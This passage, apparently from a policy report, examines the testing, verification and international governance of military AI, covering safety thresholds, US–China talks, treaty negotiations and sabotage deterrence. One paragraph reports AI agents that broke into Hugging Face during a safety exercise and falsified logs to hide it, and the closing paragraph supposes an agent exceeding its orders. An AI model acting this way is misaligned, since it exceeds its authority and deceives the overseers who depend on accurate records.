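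A contract is therefore a useful stopgap but a poor substitute for rules that apply to every supplier. It is also odd for a company to decide which weapons a democracy may have. OpenAI publicly agrees, saying that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It also backs federal testing of advanced models, possibly by a centre in the Commerce Department. Such a centre could spare each agency repeating the same basic tests, though the Pentagon would still have to test the models under wartime conditions.

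### Safety-critical thresholds and the cost of delay

Khlaaf and Myers West want the government to set the standard, using the one that already applies to other dangerous machinery. During the Cold War, nuclear regulators started from the amount of harm that society would accept and worked back to the failure rate they could allow. Khlaaf and Myers West argued in 2025 that AI companies have replaced such thresholds with vaguer ideas of safety and used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. They see no reason to exempt broadly trained models from the assurance that defence systems normally need.

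In civil aviation, engineers must show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers instead analyse each part and add backups. If three computers each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

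This approach doesn't carry over easily to neural networks, because three copies of a classifier will all make the same mistake. No current frontier model could meet the aviation threshold in a job where one wrong answer is enough to kill people, so for those jobs the proposal is in effect a ban until somebody finds a better method. But a model could still be used wherever something more dependable stops its errors from causing harm. Engineers could, for instance, let a model steer a drone while a simple, separately tested device prevents the drone from releasing a weapon outside a fixed area. The proposal would give them an incentive to build systems in which an unreliable part can do little damage.

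Delaying a military system to test it can also lead to deaths. Nobody dies when an airliner that fails its tests stays on the ground, but soldiers waiting for better air defence are under attack in the meantime. Suppose a new program would save 10 lives a month if it works and cause 20 deaths a month if it doesn't, and there is a one in five chance that it doesn't. Fielding it at once saves an average of four lives a month. If the army first spends three months finding out for certain whether it works, it saves none during that time but an average of eight a month afterwards, because it fields the program only if it works. After six months, both policies have saved the same number of lives on average, and from then on testing is better.

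But if the troops can recognise a bad program within a month and switch it off, fielding a new program at once saves 20 more lives on average than testing it for three months. This is a good argument for sending air-defence software to the front quickly, as long as its crews can see it miss and have a backup, but not for rushing out software that picks out houses to bomb.

Armed forces can adopt the discipline behind the airline threshold without adopting the threshold itself. Under the Pentagon's own safety standard for weapons and equipment, MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. If the department applied this rule strictly to targeting software, a general or a senior civilian would have to sign off on the risk of hitting a school, and could reasonably refuse until someone had estimated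 that risk.

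## Agreements, arms control and deterrence between states

A state that tests its own weapons carefully is still at risk from a rival that doesn't. The rival's drone may fire on the state's ships by mistake, and fear of the rival may make the state less careful itself. The state therefore has reason to try to influence the rival's behavior as well. The rival gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline, somewhat more by promising in public how it will fight, and a great deal by accepting a treaty with inspections. The state can also threaten sabotage without the rival's consent, though carrying out the threat could start a war.

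### Standards, markings and circuit breakers

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make states less likely to misread each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes them from arms control, in which states agree to limits or reductions. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think it may be too early for arms control on AI because governments are still deciding what they want the technology for. They see less reason for governments to wait before being more open about it.

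Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed many confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), several of which concern testing. States could publish how they test military AI, agree on common standards, and do civilian research on AI safety together. Armed forces have a self-interested reason to cooperate because, as Scharre wrote for CNAS in March 2026, they want their weapons to work as intended.

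Common standards mainly help with ignorance, but they can also help with rivalry when each government is willing to test its systems if it expects the other to do the same. But a published standard shows only what a state is supposed to do. Its rival can't see whether a programme office followed the standard or skipped half of it to meet a deadline.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI testing. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange seems more likely to cover commercial models than targeting software, which militaries do not release publicly.

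Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. The two governments agreed on signals and on keeping clear, and promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Compliance was easy to check because captains could see when another ship cut across their bow.

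A captain who meets an uncrewed boat doesn't know whether anyone is steering it, or whether its software will treat a warning shot as an attack. States could agree on how such boats behave when somebody approaches, and they could mark the autonomous ones. Paint would show that a boat has no crew, but not whether it is operating autonomously, because an operator can switch between remote control and autonomy in a moment. A light that came on in autonomous mode would show this to a captain who trusted the boat's owner, but it would also show a hostile captain which boats to try to trick.

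Markings do not help when software responds to other software within seconds. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second halt in trading let prices start recovering, and Scharre has discussed similar "circuit breakers" for armed forces. Since no authority can halt two armies at once, each would have to build the breaker into its own systems. For example, the software might stop attacking after five automatic responses until an officer decided what to do.

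In the earlier example of escalation, each exchange made the attacks 1.2 times as strong. They are about 2.5 times as strong as at the start after five exchanges, and 95 times as strong after 25. A breaker on one side is enough to end this clash, because the other side's software then has no attacks to respond to. A state could therefore install a breaker without another state's agreement.

A state may not want a circuit breaker that pauses its automated weapons after, say, five responses, because an enemy who knew the limit could provoke five responses and then attack during the pause. Designers could reduce this risk by pausing only attacks and leaving missile defences running, although automatic missile defences have also shot down friendly aircraft. Rival states would worry less about pausing if each knew that the other had a breaker. But neither could confirm this in peacetime, and no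 pair of rivals is known to have agreed on one.

### The US–China incident channel

States have made more progress on hotlines. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

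The next exchange was due by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the governments had settled on the 27th, but whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed.

As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely trigger for a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for the same article, expected a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

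A low threshold for using the channel would produce many trivial calls, and officials might stop taking them seriously, as analysts do with a detector that raises too many false alarms. A high threshold would leave the channel almost unused, so the first call would come during a crisis, between people who had never spoken.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face shows why. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. By OpenAI's account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until a week after it ended.

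The victim may not believe even a prompt call, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. The caller would be more convincing if it sent technical details that helped the victim stop the software. But those details might reveal how the software works, and Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

A crisis hotline between states helps only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

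A hotline does not reduce the reasons for fielding a system early, and it could add to them by making accidents less harmful. Suppose a state values early fielding at 10 points but expects to lose 12 to accidents, so it waits. If a hotline cuts the expected loss to 9, the state gains by going ahead. This is a weak reason to refuse a hotline, since two nuclear powers could lose far more by misreading one accident, but it does argue against treating the hotline as a substitute for testing.

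Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow. He still thought the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

### Declarations and summits

States can also make public promises about how they will use military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to test systems throughout their working lives, train people to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

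The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It is probably most useful inside governments, where an official who wants more time for testing can cite her country's promise. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it does little about rivalry between great powers and gives American generals no assurance about Chinese drones.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has included China. At The Hague in 2023, the United States, China and dozens of other countries supported a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

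The fall in support suggests that governments have become less willing to make even unenforceable promises, but it is weak evidence about how they test military AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required realistic testing both before and after the summit, and a country that signed may have no military AI to test.

### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had shown much desire to hand over that decision, so the promise required little of them. It may still be useful if it makes each side less afraid that the other will automate its forces first. But outsiders can't verify compliance, and the agreement doesn't cover AI in warning systems.

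Trump and Xi reportedly went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

It is unclear how much the US and China agreed on human control of military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the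 Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may have made a general remark that Bessent heard as a commitment.

Even Bessent's version of the promise would change little. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm each attack. If approving the operation is enough, a general could order an offensive and let software choose every target for the rest of the day. A campaign like the American one in Iran would easily comply, because people launched it and approved the strikes, even if they had little time to check them.

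TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also complained that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials from the two countries could write such scenarios together without revealing secrets, and they would then know which decisions they most wanted to keep with people.

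Both governments have continued to compete despite these promises. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

Around 100 countries want legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty addresses rivalry more directly than a declaration does, because each state gives up a weapon on the condition that others do too. The main negotiations take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

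The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so a single one can block a decision. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28 per cent. In practice, most of the opposition comes from a few states. Before the review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

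Diplomats told the press that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some sessions of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words until after four in the morning (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας*, 2026). They reached a compromise on 21 November that gives a group of government experts two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the parties would choose at the end between a binding text, a non-binding one and a mixture (Yeni Şafak, *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*).

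The experts now have to produce a text, which is more than the talks had achieved in over ten years. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted more, a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Opponents can still refuse in 2028 to make the text binding. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The positions of China and India are less clear than those of the open opponents. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China supported banning autonomous weapons that met a demanding list of conditions, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. India has argued that a treaty would be premature. When the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, India and Russia voted against it and China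 abstained. The United States voted for it, but the resolution only requested a report.

More surprisingly, Ukraine supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting. Few armies have more to gain from drones that can finish an attack despite jamming. But a treaty might still allow those drones as long as a pilot chooses the target first.

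The General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can veto its resolutions. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. The Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its majority could negotiate one outside the convention. States did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008.

Those treaties are a mixed precedent. Many states that joined the landmine treaty destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave because they feared Russia. Members of an autonomous-weapons treaty that excluded the main military powers would probably face the same pressure to leave, since the treaty would not limit the competition between those powers.

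The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would come closest to preventing states from deploying systems before their reliability is understood. But each state would call its own weapons predictable unless the agreement specified the evidence required, such as a minimum number of independent trials under the conditions of use.

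Autonomous weapons are already subject to law. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. A commander who doesn't know how often a drone mistakes a bus for a tank can hardly judge whether using it would meet those duties. Existing law gives states a reason to test, but it sets no standard for how much testing is enough. A new treaty that covered only weapons that attack without approval would, like the Pentagon's directive, leave out decision-support software.

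### What inspectors could check

A state that keeps to a treaty while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no treaty, so governments want a way to detect cheating. Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

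Arms inspectors have no instrument for verifying how a neural network will behave. Two drones can have identical hardware even though one waits for a pilot's order and the other picks its own targets. An engineer can turn the first into the second with a software update, and can copy that update onto a thousand drones in an afternoon. Access to the network itself would not help inspectors much. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

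Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison draw three contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI. Unlike AI, nuclear weapons need large factories, and they changed over decades, which gave diplomats time to finish a treaty before it was out of date.

Inspectors could instead look at the things around the software:

| What inspectors examine | What it could show | How a state could cheat |
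|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Whether the state can train very large models | Use many small sites, or steal a finished model |
| Test records | Which trials testers ran, and the results | Leave out the failures |
| Software on a weapon | Whether it is the version that passed the tests | Load another version after the inspection |
| Conduct in the field | How fast a weapon reacts, and what it does when jammed | Add a delay so that the software seems to wait for a person |

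Data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to missile silos, because the largest use as much electricity as a city and satellites can see them. Counting chips could therefore reveal a project to train a frontier model, but it would reveal almost nothing about a tank classifier, which engineers can train on a few ordinary computers. This kind of inspection suits the general-purpose agents whose reliability is hardest to show, but not most of the drones that diplomats are discussing in Geneva.

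Test records are more directly relevant to early fielding. Suppose a state claims that its classifier made no errors in 3,000 trials, and inspectors repeat 60 of those trials, chosen at random, with new images. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. If it is 1 per cent, the chance is only about 45 per cent. Inspectors would therefore probably detect a large exaggeration of the classifier's reliability but could easily miss a moderate one.

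The state being inspected would have good reason to object, because any failure that the inspectors saw would reveal a weakness that its enemy could exploit. The two governments could have a neutral laboratory run the trials and report only whether the system passed, but both would have to trust the laboratory with pictures of their best equipment.

Inspectors can confirm that a weapon carries the tested software without reading the code. They compute the software's hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the program, and compare it with the hash of the version that passed testing. This keeps the code secret, but it doesn't rule out a change to the software after the inspection.

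Intelligence services already collect evidence of how weapons behave in the field. If a weapon reliably responds to an attack within a tenth of a second, no person approved the response. If a drone continues its attack after a jammer has cut its radio link, onboard software is steering it. But the software may only be following a vehicle that a pilot marked, which many proposed rules would allow. Observers who saw the drone crash would struggle to tell whether a person or a classifier had chosen the target.

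Such weak checks may still be worth having, because a state that plans to compete for many years has a lot to lose if its rival catches it. Return to the two-state game, in which cheating gains 6 points a round until the rival notices, after which both lose 6 in every later round. If a state values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, and inspectors have a chance q of catching it in each round, it does no better by cheating when

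q ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

A patient state, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, is deterred from cheating by an 11 per cent chance of discovery per round. A state that expects a war soon, with δ at 0.6, is deterred only if the chance is at least 67 per cent. Inspections that deter cheating in quiet years may therefore fail to do so just before a war. This calculation also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest state, which would be hard to justify for inspections of software.

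Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers must help lead the development of better methods, because diplomats can't develop them alone. But researchers can't supply the political will. Agreements can lapse even where inspectors have good instruments. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

States that can't reach an agreement might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They thought the great powers were already in roughly this situation.

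The proposal depends on four claims:

1. States would see a rival's bid for dominance as a threat to their survival.
2. They would notice the bid in time.
3. They could stop it by sabotage without paying too high a price.
4. The rival would expect this and hold back.

The claim about survival is plausible if the bid is for superintelligence, because a state that controlled such a system might be able to disable its rivals' weapons, including their nuclear forces. The systems that armies use now do not plausibly threaten a rival's survival, so no state would attack a data centre to stop another from building a better tank classifier. The proposal could therefore restrain the largest AI projects while doing little to change the early fielding of ordinary military software.

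A bid for dominance is harder to detect than a missile launch. A company trains one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, and no clear signal shows when one of them becomes such a bid. Suppose a rival has 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid. An intelligence service recognises the real one 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct. A breakthrough in method might also let a small project succeed, and satellite images would not reveal it.

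Stopping a project looks easier, at least the first time. Saboteurs could bribe an employee, corrupt a training run, or attack a data centre's power supply and cooling. If that failed, a state could bomb the data centre. The closest precedent is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which did not start a war.

Stuxnet only delayed Iran, which went on enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A data centre is also easier to replace than a secret enrichment plant, and if the developers kept a copy of the model elsewhere, an attacker might gain only a few weeks.

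Sabotage could provoke very damaging retaliation when the target has nuclear weapons. Suppose a state counts a rival's dominance as a loss of 100 points, believes a warning of that dominance has a one in three chance of being right, and gives sabotage an even chance of working. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of about 17 points, so it makes sense only if the expected loss from retaliation is smaller. The threat of sabotage won't deter a rival that expects the state to make this calculation and decide not to attack.

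A rival that does take the threat seriously may not hold back either. It could bury, spread out or hide its data centres. Each of these steps would make an innocent project look more like a bid for dominance and give its enemies a reason to strike before the work was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang saw some of these dangers and wanted states to make their threats clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and be more open about what they were doing.

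The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, each could wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. A state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. This puts it under pressure to attack on uncertain evidence, increasingly so as the rival gets closer.

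Nuclear deterrence was not stable by itself. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, the United States and the Soviet Union kept seeking an advantage through larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. The resulting instability led them to negotiate limits. If AI followed the same course, the threat of sabotage would give states a motive for inspections but would not replace them.

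The threat of sabotage could also encourage states to deploy AI agents early. A state that wants to be able to sabotage a data centre at short notice has to get into the centre's networks in peacetime and stay there. AI agents are well suited to this work, but intelligence services could hardly test them on the real target first. If an agent exceeded its orders inside a rival's power grid, the rival might mistake this for the start of a war.
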